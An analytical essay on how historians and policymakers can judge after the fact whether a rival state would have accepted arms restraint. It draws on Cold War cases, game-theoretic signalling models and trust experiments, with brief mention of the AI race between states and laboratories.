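# Judging after the fact whether a rival would have accepted restraint

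## What does it mean to say that a rival would have accepted restraint?

After two states have raced to build a dangerous weapon, historians and former officials often argue about whether the race had to happen. Typically, nobody seriously tried for an agreement, and someone later says that one was possible. A much-discussed case is President Truman's decision in 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb without first sounding out Moscow about a mutual halt. The claim that Stalin would have agreed to a halt is counterfactual, meaning that it is about what would have happened if something had been different. Because nobody made the offer, the archives contain no reply to it, and anyone who makes the claim needs another way to test it.

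Most of the evidence comes from the Cold War, but people now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. The United States and China are competing to develop it, as are the leading laboratories, and a common argument against slowing down is that the others would not do the same. If that argument is wrong, the competitors are running risks they could have agreed to avoid. But a competitor that slows down when the others would not loses ground for nothing.

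### Two kinds of rival, two errors

Restraint means not building, testing or deploying a capability that a government could pursue, whether it holds back alone or by agreement. A willing rival would hold back for as long as the other side did. An unwilling rival would refuse restraint, or accept it and cheat. A government deciding whether to race does not know which kind of rival it faces, so it could mistakenly race against a willing rival or hold back against an unwilling one.

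| | The rival is willing | The rival is unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **One's own side holds back** | Mutual restraint | Exploited restraint: the rival goes ahead, openly or in secret |
| **One's own side races** | Needless race | A race that no agreement would have prevented |

The cell for mutual restraint assumes that the rival can see the other side holding back. A rival that is willing to hold back may still race out of fear if it cannot see this.

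Here, arming is "needless" only if the rival would have reciprocated restraint. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) uses a wider test, asking whether a buildup is the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If the state's surroundings require the buildup, arming is the best policy even if it provokes a war; otherwise, it leaves the state less secure. By that test, a state can arm unwisely even against a rival that would never have accepted restraint, for instance by building far more than it needs to deter an attack.

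Game theorists describe the two kinds of rival by how each would rank the possible outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, long the usual model of the nuclear arms race, each side's first choice is to arm alone, followed by both sides holding back, both arming, and, last, holding back alone. A side with this ranking does better by arming whatever the other does, so it is an unwilling rival unless there is some check on cheating. Yet it still prefers mutual restraint to a race. A leader's private remark that the race is a disaster for everyone is therefore weaker evidence of willingness than it looks, because a leader who planned to cheat could sincerely say the same.

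*The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993) argued for a different model, the Perceptual Dilemma. In this model, both superpowers most prefer mutual reductions and least prefer disarming while the other arms, but each believes the other would most prefer to arm alone. Two rivals willing to accept restraint then race because each thinks the other is unwilling. The evidence included a survey that asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) had earlier used survey data from the United States Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, along with public declarations from both countries. The surveys are much stronger evidence for the American half of the model than for the Soviet half, because senators can report their own preferences, while stand-ins and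 foreign legislators can only guess at what the Politburo wanted.

### Five claims that need different evidence

Someone who says that a rival would have accepted restraint may mean any of five things:

- The rival was not racing as hard as the other side feared.
- It preferred mutual restraint to a race.
- It would have accepted a particular offer.
- It would have complied with the agreement.
- It would have gone on complying as leaders and technology changed.

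How hard a rival raced is usually the easiest to establish, since missiles, budgets and test flights leave traces that someone can count later. It is also easy to get too much out of the count. Suppose that country A, racing country B to build long-range rockets, expects B to have 200 of them within five years. When B opens its archives, historians find that it had 20. A retired official in A concludes that B would have accepted the total ban that some of A's diplomats had wanted to propose in the second year. But B may have had only 20 rockets because its engines kept exploding, while its leader ordered more every month. Or B may have wanted exactly 20, enough to threaten A's capital, and would have signed a ceiling of 50 and rejected a ban outright. The count proves that A overestimated B. To learn about the ban, one would want the minutes of a meeting at which B's leaders discussed a ban,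 or something close to one. (A count of 200 would not have settled the matter either, since a frightened B might have built 200 rockets while wishing for a way out.)

It is harder to find out what a rival preferred, because fear and ambition can lead states to build the same weapons. The political scientist Robert Jervis studied this problem as the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, and they respond in kind. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, argues that behaviour alone rarely reveals the motive. If it did, he adds, states would presumably recognise a security dilemma when they were in one and try to cope with it. He instead looks in the archives for signs that leaders feared the other side and would have welcomed measures to stabilise the situation. He considers the evidence on the nuclear competition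 after the mid-1960s fairly encouraging. Leaders on both sides dreaded falling behind, and he finds little sign that they sought superiority for political leverage.

A frightened rival, though, would not necessarily have accepted restraint. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) distinguishes greedy states, for which the standard prescription is deterrence, from insecure ones, for which the right policy is less simple. Jervis describes insecure states that no reasonable gesture would reassure, and thinks that conciliating them would be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. If each of two states feels safe only with a larger army than the other, both may honestly say they want security, but no treaty can give it to both.

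Whether a rival would have accepted an offer depends on its terms. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009), the plan failed because the Russians were already working hard on their own bomb and had no interest in giving it up. But the work itself doesn't show that they would have refused every offer, since a state that feared an American monopoly would have done the same. Jervis makes a more general argument. He finds it hard to imagine any reasonable American effort that would have persuaded the Soviet Union to forgo nuclear weapons, because Stalin, of all people, could not have felt secure in a world where only the capitalists knew how to build them. This argument applies to every possible offer, since no treaty could have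 erased what American physicists knew. It is still an inference from Stalin's character and situation, and it does not necessarily apply to a later weapon that neither side had yet built.

Whether a rival would have complied depends partly on the agreement's design. A rival weighs what it would gain by cheating against the chance of being caught, which depends on verification, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps the agreement. The same government might keep a treaty that allowed inspections and cheat on one that did not. Anyone who claims that it "would have complied" therefore has to specify the terms of the agreement.

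The last claim, that the rival would have kept complying, is about people who may not have been in power when the offer was open. Jervis points out that even a state certain that its rival means well now cannot ignore the chance that the rival will turn aggressive later, and cannot credibly guarantee its own future conduct either. For a treaty signed in Stalin's last years, the evidence would have to cover Khrushchev and Brezhnev, and any new weapons that might have tempted them to leave it.

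### Who the rival is, and when

So far "the rival" has meant a single actor with one set of preferences. Realists, who explain world politics by the interests and power of states, make this simplification on purpose. Jervis notes in an essay on arms control that they look for the sources of conflict and cooperation in states rather than in individuals, interest groups or bureaucracies. The simplification is risky for judging an untried agreement because the leader, the armed forces, the weapons industry and the scientists may want different things, and some of them may be able to block or evade what another has signed.

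Jervis gives examples from both superpowers. Some American commanders still wanted nuclear superiority in order to coerce the Soviet Union after their political leaders had accepted that the Soviets could retaliate against any attack. Most civilians who sought superiority wanted it as insurance in case of war, to strengthen deterrence or to quiet critics at home. On the Soviet side, the army in Europe kept an offensive posture that made the country less secure. Few civilian leaders knew the details, and neither Brezhnev nor his immediate successors wanted to confront the generals. So even if a marshal's memorandum demanding superiority and a physicist's private doubts about the whole programme were both genuine, a historian would still have to work out whose view would have decided the reply to an offer.

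A leader's interests can also differ from the country's. According to the same account, Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify repression and his own absolute power, so a calmer world would have weakened that justification even if it made the Soviet Union safer.

A rival's willingness to accept restraint can also change. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to work out when cooperation is more likely. The chances improve when each side loses little if exploited, gains little by exploiting the other, benefits greatly from mutual cooperation, suffers greatly from mutual hostility, and expects the other to cooperate. Some of these conditions depend on the terms of the agreement, while others can change with a new weapon or the other side's recent behaviour. Jervis's later article suggests that the arms competition may have become a true security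 dilemma in the mid-1960s, once the Soviet Union had a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A judgement about whether Moscow would have accepted restraint in 1946 therefore does not settle whether it would have done so in 1970.

Firmness from the other side can also lead a rival to show restraint. In Jervis's reading, Stalin held back mainly where he expected a strong Western response. People who look for lost agreements tend to ask whether a more conciliatory offer would have worked, but Jervis remarks that a full treatment would also cover whether a tougher position would have brought a better result.

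### Missed opportunities and the realist objection

The political scientist Deborah Welch Larson supplied the standard term, "missed opportunity," for an agreement that both sides passed up. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (Larson 1997) defines it as a situation in which the parties to a conflict preferred, or would have preferred, at least one alternative to having no agreement. That alternative need not be the best available, but both parties have to prefer it, so a historian who proves that Moscow was willing must still show that Washington would have signed. The definition does not mention cheating. A side that planned to cheat would also have preferred the agreement to none, and the other side would have preferred it only as long as it did not know about the plan.

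Many realists doubt that there were often agreements that both rivals would have preferred to none. Hard-core realists, as Larson calls them, hold that states compete for territory, arms and influence because their interests conflict. If so, most missed opportunities are illusions, because no such agreement existed. Soft-core realists accept that states can cooperate as long as each reciprocates, and they blame failures on uncertainty and on anarchy, the lack of any authority above states that could enforce a bargain. Larson argues that states often fail to cooperate even when their preferences are compatible, because policymakers misread the opponent's motives. A leader who distrusts the other side dismisses its proposals, and he often gains domestically by doing so, since an external enemy helps to legitimise his rule or his foreign policy. In *Anatomy of mistrust* (1997), she concluded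 that Soviet and American goals during the Cold War were frequently complementary, and that the two governments missed numerous chances to control the arms race because neither trusted the other.

Like Larson, Kydd (2007), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, puts trust at the centre of his theory, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the Soviet Union did not deserve to be trusted and Cold War suspicion was therefore mostly well founded. He and Larson can agree on how suspicious American officials were and still disagree about whether they were right to be. American documents cannot settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on what Soviet leaders wanted and would have done.

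Jervis adds a possibility that fits neither position well, which he calls a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides might give up the chance to expand if they could be made secure, but new technology, a shift in relative power or events that neither controls make that security impossible. There is then no missed opportunity for radically better relations, even if neither side is greedy. He concluded that the Cold War was at root a clash of social systems that even the best diplomacy could not have ended. The historian Francis Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls reading the article three or four times, amazed that Jervis, of all people, did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War.

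Jervis is pessimistic about good relations in general, but on narrower matters he comes much closer to Larson. The outlines of a European settlement that both sides could tolerate existed by the early 1950s, yet the governments took almost a quarter of a century to formalise it. He thinks they might have stabilised it sooner if they had better understood each other's fears. He also believes that more empathy and political ingenuity could have moved them towards a common interest in limiting nuclear arms. One can therefore believe that the Cold War was unavoidable but that some particular weapon was avoidable. The realist objection is weaker against a claim about limiting one weapon than against hopes of a general reconciliation, because both sides might have gained from the limit while competing over everything else. Even for such a limit, the evidence from the Soviet side is thin. The documents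 available to Jervis in 2001 did not indicate that Moscow would have reciprocated any conceivable American peace initiative, and he warned that even complete records might not be enough to answer the question.

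## Why does racing tell each side so little about the other?

A rival's racing does little to show whether it would have accepted restraint, because fear and ambition can produce the same build-up. Even a rival willing to accept restraint would probably have raced if it saw the other side racing. This limits what can be learned from a rival's conduct, the most obvious evidence about it, since in the disputed cases the rival usually raced.

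### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here the odds are the probability that the rival is willing divided by the probability that it is unwilling. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the rival is willing divided by the probability of the same evidence if it is unwilling. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

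Suppose country A thinks there is a 0.40 probability that country B is willing to accept restraint, which gives odds of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. A races. An unwilling B would certainly race, and a willing B would race with probability 0.95 because it sees A racing. When B races, A multiplies its odds by 0.95 and gets about 0.63, or a probability of about 0.39. A therefore learns almost nothing from B's buildup of a dangerous arsenal about whether B would have accepted restraint.

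Suppose A instead offers mutual restraint on terms each side can check. A willing B accepts with probability only 0.7, since it may dislike the terms or suspect a trick. An unwilling B accepts with probability 0.2, perhaps because it hopes to cheat.

| What A sees | Probability if B is willing | Probability if B is unwilling | Likelihood ratio | A's belief that B is willing, starting from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
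| B races while A races | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| B accepts the offer | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.70 |
| B refuses the offer | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.20 |

The result for the race doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If a willing B would race with probability 0.80, A's belief that B was willing would still fall only to 0.35. A's own conduct matters much more. If A had held back, and a willing B would then race only one time in four, seeing B race would lower A's belief to 0.14. B's missiles are therefore much stronger evidence that B was unwilling if B built them while A held back than if B built them in answer to A's.

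After the first year of racing, later years tell A very little more about B. A willing B that raced in the first year because A was racing has the same reason to race in the second. Multiplying the odds by 0.95 ten times would bring A's belief down to 0.29, but that calculation treats each year as independent evidence.

It can still be rational to take alarm at a rival's build-up. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) models an arms race in which escalation rationally increases fear even when nobody is biased. How much fear should increase depends on how often a willing state in the same position would have refrained. If half of all willing states in B's position would have refrained, B's racing would lower A's belief that B is willing from 0.40 to 0.25. In the model, weak states and states facing high costs of racing and war are especially likely to refrain, to signal benign intentions.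 A build-up by such a state is therefore greater cause for alarm than the same build-up by an equal.

### The spiral and deterrence models

Two people can watch the same race and take it as confirmation of opposite views. Jervis described the two views in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) as the spiral model and the deterrence model. In the spiral model, states exaggerate each other's hostility, rely on threats when conciliation would have worked, and frighten each other into arming further. In the deterrence model, the danger comes from an aggressor that thinks its opponents lack the strength or the will to resist, so conciliation encourages it. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models a state adopts a policy in the false expectation that the other side will comply, but the misperceptions are opposite.

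Both models predict that B will arm if A does, out of fear in the spiral model and out of ambition in the deterrence model. They differ over what B would do if A held back, which a race prevents anyone from seeing. The choice between them still matters a great deal because, according to the same notes, often either carrots or sticks will work and the other will make things worse.

Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* formalizes the deterrence model, in which races arise when two states have a conflict of interest and at least one side's ability to bear the strain of higher military spending is uncertain. In such a race, A could learn a good deal about how much B can afford, but it would not learn whether B would have preferred to spend the money on something else if A had done the same.

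### What a signal has to cost

Each side can learn more only if the other does something that a rival unwilling to accept restraint would not do. Assurances alone are rarely enough, because an unwilling rival can give them too. Kaiser Wilhelm II told the *Daily Telegraph* that Germany was building its navy against the Japanese, but this made relations with Britain worse.

Talk may fail even between states that have no doubts about each other's aims. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two countries that each get a slightly imprecise estimate of whether military technology favours the attacker. A country races if its estimate shows a clear advantage for the attacker. A country whose estimate shows a slightly smaller advantage also races, because it worries that the other's estimate shows a larger one. The same worry then applies at each lower estimate in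 turn, so neither country ever cooperates, even when each is certain that the other would reciprocate. This result holds only if racing is not too risky for a country in doubt. In many versions of the model, letting the countries talk first does not help.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, looked at actions that carry a cost. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his model in a simple form. Two sides meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to hold back or race. Each knows its own type but not the other's, and after the first round each sees what the other did. The payoffs in the second round are:

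| Outcome for one side | If it is willing | If it is unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It races while the other holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while the other races | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, the size of the first step. Both types lose the same amount if the other side exploits them, but an unwilling side that holds back also gives up the extra gain from exploiting the other, which a willing side doesn't have. A willing side will therefore risk a larger first step than an unwilling side would take just to appear willing.

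We can work out how large the step has to be from these payoffs. Let t be the probability each side assigns to the other being willing. Suppose willing sides hold back in the first round, unwilling sides race, and a willing side holds back in the second round only if the other held back in the first.

- A willing side can expect t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α if it holds back first, and tα if it races first. When t is below one half, holding back is better as long as α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t).
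- An unwilling side can expect t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α if it fakes restraint, and 2tα if it races at once. Faking does not pay if α is more than 2t.

Between those limits, only a willing side holds back in the first round, so by doing so it proves its type.

| Initial trust (t) | Smallest first step that an unwilling side won't fake | Largest first step that a willing side will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
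| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Kydd is optimistic because a suitable step exists at any level of trust above zero. But as trust falls, the step has to be smaller and the room for error shrinks. A government can't measure α, and at a trust of 0.10 it could easily offer too little to be convincing or ask for more than a frightened rival would risk. If early contacts led nowhere, the reason may be that neither side tried a step of about the right size, rather than that the rival was unwilling.

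Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The experimenters assigned each player's type, so they knew who was willing. As Kydd predicted, a cooperative first move was a better sign of willingness when the first-round stakes were high. Willing players made nearly 85 per cent of these moves at the highest stakes, but fewer than 60 per cent at the lowest. Yet even with high initial trust and the most favourable stakes, both players cooperated in the second round in only 54 per cent of the pairs where both were willing. Anyone who took a failure to cooperate as proof that at least one player was unwilling would often have been wrong.

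Some willing players raced in the first round even though they would have done better, on average, by holding back. They guessed the other player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for willing players who held back. They also raised their trust by less when the other player had cooperated. Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers may be more rational than their subjects, so the size of these effects may not carry over to governments.

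### Wrong beliefs that nothing contradicts

Mistaken beliefs can last indefinitely in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine defined in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). Each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in the game, but they can be wrong about situations that never arise.

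Suppose two states, A and B, are in an arms race, and A keeps building because it believes B would build in secret if A stopped. Every year A's analysts correctly forecast that B will build too. Their record is no evidence of what B would do if A stopped, because A has never stopped, but it may still give A's leaders confidence in everything the analysts believe about B, including that. B's analysts may have an equally good record and still be wrong about what A would do if B stopped.

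Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such untested beliefs "superstitions" and apply the idea to economic policymakers. A player could get rid of a superstition by experimenting, but impatient players experiment little, according to lecture slides from LSE. A head of government is often impatient because he would be blamed at once if an experiment in restraint failed, while his successors would enjoy much of the benefit if it worked. The opposite mistake, trusting an unwilling rival, is more likely to be discovered, and psychologists have studied this one-sided feedback in experiments.

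Two sides that begin by holding back can still end up in a race from which they learn nothing about each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, model two sides that take turns to move first, where the side moving second sometimes mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one. Suppose both are willing to accept restraint. A holds back, but B misreads this as arming and arms on its next turn. A, unaware of the misreading, becomes more suspicious and arms as well. B would expect A to arm at this point whether or not A was willing, so seeing it happen doesn't change B's belief about A. If misreadings are rare enough, and each is therefore alarming enough, the two can stay in conflict permanently. If A had been able to see B's mistake, it would have made allowances and gone on holding back, and the two would eventually have reached peace.

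In another version of the model, each generation of leaders knows only the other side's latest move and not how the conflict began. The longer the two sides have dealt with each other, the more chances an accident has had to start a conflict, so conflict becomes weaker evidence that the other side is unwilling. Suppose that each peaceful move has a one-in-ten chance of being misread, and that one misreading is enough to start a lasting conflict. By the model's formula, leaders in conflict after a single encounter should lower their belief that the other side is willing from 0.40 to 0.06. After ten encounters, they should lower it only to 0.30, and after thirty, to 0.39. So a historian who can reconstruct how a race began has better evidence than one who knows only that it lasted for decades.

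Kydd concluded that tragic spirals between states that only want security are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this holds when the two sides meet only once. In their model, when the sides meet repeatedly and have short memories, better information makes accidental conflicts rarer but longer, because each misreading does more damage to trust. The share of time spent in conflict does not fall to zero, however rare misreadings become. This result is a reason not to assume that needless races were rare, although a model can't show how common they were.

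### The race changes the rival

All these calculations treat the rival's type as fixed. A long race can change it.

Part of the change is in public opinion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky review some evidence from ethnic conflicts. In Uganda, exposure to ethnic conflict in the early 2000s reduced people's general trust in others and strengthened their ethnic identity. Croatian villages that could pick up nationalist Serbian radio programmes, made for Serbian listeners, voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties. Neither study is about governments in an arms race, but years of official warnings about an enemy probably have some similar effect.

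A race also creates groups with an interest in continuing it, such as the officers who command the new weapons and the managers and workers who make them. A leader who could have cancelled a programme at the planning stage may find it much harder to close the factories. A government that would have agreed never to test a weapon may also refuse to give it up after paying for it and basing war plans on it.

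Racing can change whether a rival is willing to accept restraint, so later evidence may not show whether it was willing at the start. Suppose rival B had a 0.40 chance of being willing at the start, and that ten years of racing makes half of all willing rivals unwilling but never makes an unwilling rival willing. If a historian then proves that B was unwilling in the tenth year, the probability that B was willing at the start is still 0.25. Evidence of later willingness can mislead too, since a race may exhaust a rival that wanted superiority at first and would later have settled for a limit.

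Late offers also tell A less about B, because by then a willing B may have good reason to distrust them. If a willing B would accept a late offer with probability 0.4, compared with 0.7 for an early one, a late refusal lowers A's belief that B is willing only from 0.40 to 0.33, whereas an early refusal would have lowered it to 0.20. This matters when historians consider real offers and their results, because a government may make its first serious offer only after years of racing.

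### Do rivals reveal themselves in other ways?

One fair objection is that governments judge a rival by more than its arsenal. They also read its military doctrine, study its spending and watch how it behaves elsewhere. Yoder and Haynes list several ways scholars think a state can show benign intentions: reducing military investment, buying mainly defensive weapons, passing up easy opportunities to expand, or joining institutions that constrain it. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, reply that such conduct is either too risky for a frightened state or so safe that a hostile one would imitate it while waiting for a better moment. Yoder and Haynes answer that this doesn't justify ignoring the evidence, since a rational government has to take account of any signal that a benign state is more likely to send than a hostile one.

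A government can learn something about a rival during a race, as the objection says, but how much depends on whether a rival willing to accept restraint would have behaved differently in the same race. Total military spending, like the arsenal, is poor evidence because a willing rival would also have spent heavily. The kind of weapon a rival builds is more useful evidence where defensive and offensive weapons are easy to tell apart, but a missile that can retaliate against a city can also strike it first. Doctrine is also ambiguous, because a rival may plan to attack early out of ambition or because its generals expect to lose if they wait.

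B's conduct outside the arms race is often better evidence of its aims than its arms building, because A's building programme does not force B to seize a weak neighbour or to leave it alone. If B repeatedly passes up easy gains, that counts against its being bent on expansion. But knowing B's general aims is not enough to establish how it would have answered an offer to limit one weapon.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. If A found three such pieces, each twice as probable if B were willing to accept restraint as if it were not, A's belief that B was willing would rise from 0.40 to 0.84. But a restrained doctrine, a modest budget and a small deployment may all follow from one decision, such as postponing a programme because its engines had failed. They would then count as one piece of evidence, and if that were also twice as probable with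 B willing, A's belief would rise only to 0.57.

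## Why is being cheated easier to see than racing for nothing?

If a government holds back and its rival cheats, the government will probably find out sooner or later, because the rival will have a weapon it had promised not to build. But if the government races against a rival that would have accepted restraint, it may never learn of its mistake. Officials would therefore know of more cases of misplaced trust than of misplaced distrust, even if the two mistakes were equally common.

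### What people learn when they refuse to trust

The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning studied this problem in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Their participants played a trust game in which they could keep €7.50 or hand it to a stranger. If they handed it over, it grew to €30, and the stranger could return half or keep everything. Participants watched short videos of 56 strangers and decided whether to trust each one. Some then learned how every stranger had behaved, some learned this only about the strangers they had trusted, and some learned nothing.

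PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* reports that 120 participants thought 52 per cent of the strangers would share the money, when 80 per cent did. They underestimated the strangers whether or not the experimenters paid them for accuracy. Participants who learned what every stranger had done raised their estimate to 71 per cent, while the others remained too pessimistic. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues write in *Trust as a personal resource* that full feedback eliminated the bias, but by these figures about a third of it was left.

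The pessimism cost players money, because at the true rate of sharing, handing over €7.50 brought back €12 on average. A player who kept the €7.50 therefore gave up an average of €4.50. If he heard only about the strangers he trusted, he never saw that loss, but he saw every time one of them kept the money.

The experiment is better evidence that one-sided feedback preserves distrust than that it creates distrust, because participants arrived pessimistic and those who got no feedback stayed pessimistic too. It is also a little surprising that one-sided feedback taught people so little. Someone who trusted a random half of the strangers would have seen about 22 of those 28 share the money. He could have credited his own skill at picking people and gone on assuming that the other 28 were cheats. A government that always races gets even less information, so it is closer to the participants who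 got no feedback.

The same researchers have found similar pessimism in many other groups. Across their studies, about 75 per cent of people in the trust game prove trustworthy, and participants underestimate the figure by 20 to 30 per cent. In 51 seminars for senior executives of an international bank, every group underestimated it by at least 15 per cent.

People often trust strangers even when they think the odds are too poor. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe two studies in which participants estimated the chance of repayment at 45 and 59 per cent, when the true rates were 79 and 90 per cent. Judging by these estimates and the odds they demanded before betting the same money in a lottery, only 30 per cent should have trusted their partner, but 64 per cent did in one study and 56 per cent in the other. The researchers think that people feel obliged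 to trust because refusing would insult the other person.

This sense of obligation sometimes lets people discover that they were too cynical. Rival governments probably feel much less of it. In two studies by the same researchers, 63 and 56 per cent of students trusted their partner in the ordinary trust game, but only 31 and 36 per cent of the same students cooperated when the payoffs were presented as a prisoner's dilemma, with both players choosing at once. Other people, asked what the two games reminded them of, compared the prisoner's dilemma to chess and poker and the trust game to helping a friend. An arms race presumably looks more like poker to the officials running it. These officials also decide in committees, and Dunning and colleagues cite evidence that people trust less when they discuss the choice as a group.

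### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called a bias in learning from experience the "hot stove effect". People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not, so they discover when they have overrated something but keep underrating what they avoid.

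Suppose 100 governments face willing rivals and 100 face unwilling ones. Each government takes a small step of restraint and watches whether its rival reciprocates. A willing rival sometimes misreads the step, so it reciprocates with probability 0.8, while an unwilling rival reciprocates with probability 0.2 to keep the other side hopeful. A government whose rival fails to reciprocate never tries again.

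| Steps so far | Willing rivals wrongly written off | Unwilling rivals still wrongly trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 49 | 1 |

The two kinds of mistake are equally common after the first step. By the third, the governments have identified nearly all the unwilling rivals but have also given up on almost half of the willing ones. This happens because a government stops collecting evidence after a bad result. No government in the example is biased against its rival or misreads the evidence.

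More patient governments would write off fewer willing rivals but be exploited more often. If each government gave up only after a second disappointment, it would leave about 10 willing rivals written off after the three steps instead of 49. But about 10 unwilling rivals would still be trusted, and unwilling rivals would have exploited a step of restraint about 189 times, compared with 99 under the stricter rule. Denrell and March make the same point about learning in general: protection against rejecting good options too early makes people persist longer with bad ones.

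Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias persists even when a bad impression leads to fewer trials rather than none. This matters for rival states because they seldom break off all contact. In his example, someone repeatedly tries an option whose payoffs vary but average zero. After two tries, he makes ten more if the average so far is above zero, but only one more if it is below. On average, ten further results dilute a first impression of +1 to about +0.17, while one further result raises a first impression of −1 only to −0.67. When the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, about 59 per cent of such learners end up with a negative estimate.

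Enough experience removes this bias. Denrell also finds that learners who apply Bayes' rule correctly have no bias on average. Yet when he assumes bell-shaped distributions for the payoffs and for the learners' initial beliefs, most still end up too pessimistic, and a minority who are too optimistic offset them in the average. So when most of a government's experts distrust a rival, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, especially if they all formed their views from the same few early disappointments.

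### Betrayal and bad luck

People also seem to dislike being cheated more than they dislike losing the same amount by chance. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) offered students a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. In one version, a draw from an urn decided the result. In another, a second participant decided, and could earn $15 by being fair or $22 by leaving the first with $8. Each student said how likely the $15 would have to be for them to take the gamble.

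Someone who cared only about the average payoff would accept a probability of 0.29. With the urn, the average answer was 0.37, or 0.32 when the draw also determined a second, passive participant's payoff. When the second participant made the choice, the average answer rose to 0.54. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to a cost of betrayal beyond the money, but acknowledge other possible explanations, such as a dislike of giving up control.

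The students had good reason to be distrustful in this game, because only 9 of the 31 people who could have cheated their partner chose not to. So many may have cheated because it cost the partner only $2, whereas in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's game it cost him his whole stake. Trustworthiness ranged from 29 to 90 per cent among ordinary people playing for pocket money, so we can't infer from these experiments how many governments would keep a treaty.

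Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, extended the study to six countries. On average, participants wanted the chance of a good result to be 15 percentage points higher when a person decided the outcome than when a random draw did. The gap was 25 points in Oman, 22 in the United States, 16 in Turkey and 11 in Switzerland. It was 9 points in China and 8 in Brazil, too small to rule out chance. But the samples were small, and the researchers found no significant difference between the United States and any other country in their regressions.

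Other experiments conflict with this result. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) told some students that they had a 46 per cent chance of doubling $5. Only 29 per cent would bet the money in a lottery at those odds, and significantly more would hand it to a stranger. They also note that Hong and Bohnet (2006) replicated the original result only in part. Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that people fear betrayal when they set their conditions in advance, but are reluctant to show distrust once they face a particular person. Governments usually set their conditions in advance, without the rival present, so betrayal aversion is more likely to affect them than the 2011 result alone would suggest.

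A leader who accepts a risk from an accident but rejects an equal risk from a broken promise will tend to favour racing, even when it is no safer than holding back. The main danger of holding back is that the rival will cheat, while many of the dangers of a race are accidents, such as a false alarm or a faulty weapon.

### Who gets the blame

A broken agreement is easy to turn into a political story. When German troops marched into Prague in March 1939, less than six months after the Munich agreement, it was clear that Hitler had broken his word and that Neville Chamberlain had trusted him. Politicians have cited Munich to argue against concessions ever since. It is hard to name a leader who is similarly known for racing against a rival that would have stopped.

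A needless race is usually the work of many officials over many years, and each new weapon looks reasonable given what the rival has just built. No single event reveals that the rival would have accepted restraint. Because the rival kept building, the adviser who warned that it would appears to have been right, while a colleague who favoured an offer cannot point to the agreement the government failed to get.

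An agreement that works also attracts little attention. *Vulnerability or resilience?* reviews research from 1993 by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others on why trust is easier to lose than to gain. People in these studies needed more examples of good behaviour to decide that someone had a good trait than examples of bad behaviour to decide that someone had a bad one. One treaty violation may therefore hurt a rival's reputation more than ten years of honest reporting by both sides helps it.

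This asymmetry has exceptions. Some cheating stays secret for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did after Moscow signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons. While the secret lasts, the side holding back is likely to think too well of its rival. A government also sometimes discovers that it was too suspicious, as the United States did when satellite images showed few Soviet missiles and when its troops found no banned weapons programme in Iraq. But these discoveries showed only what the other side possessed, and left open what it would have signed.

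### What the accounts leave out

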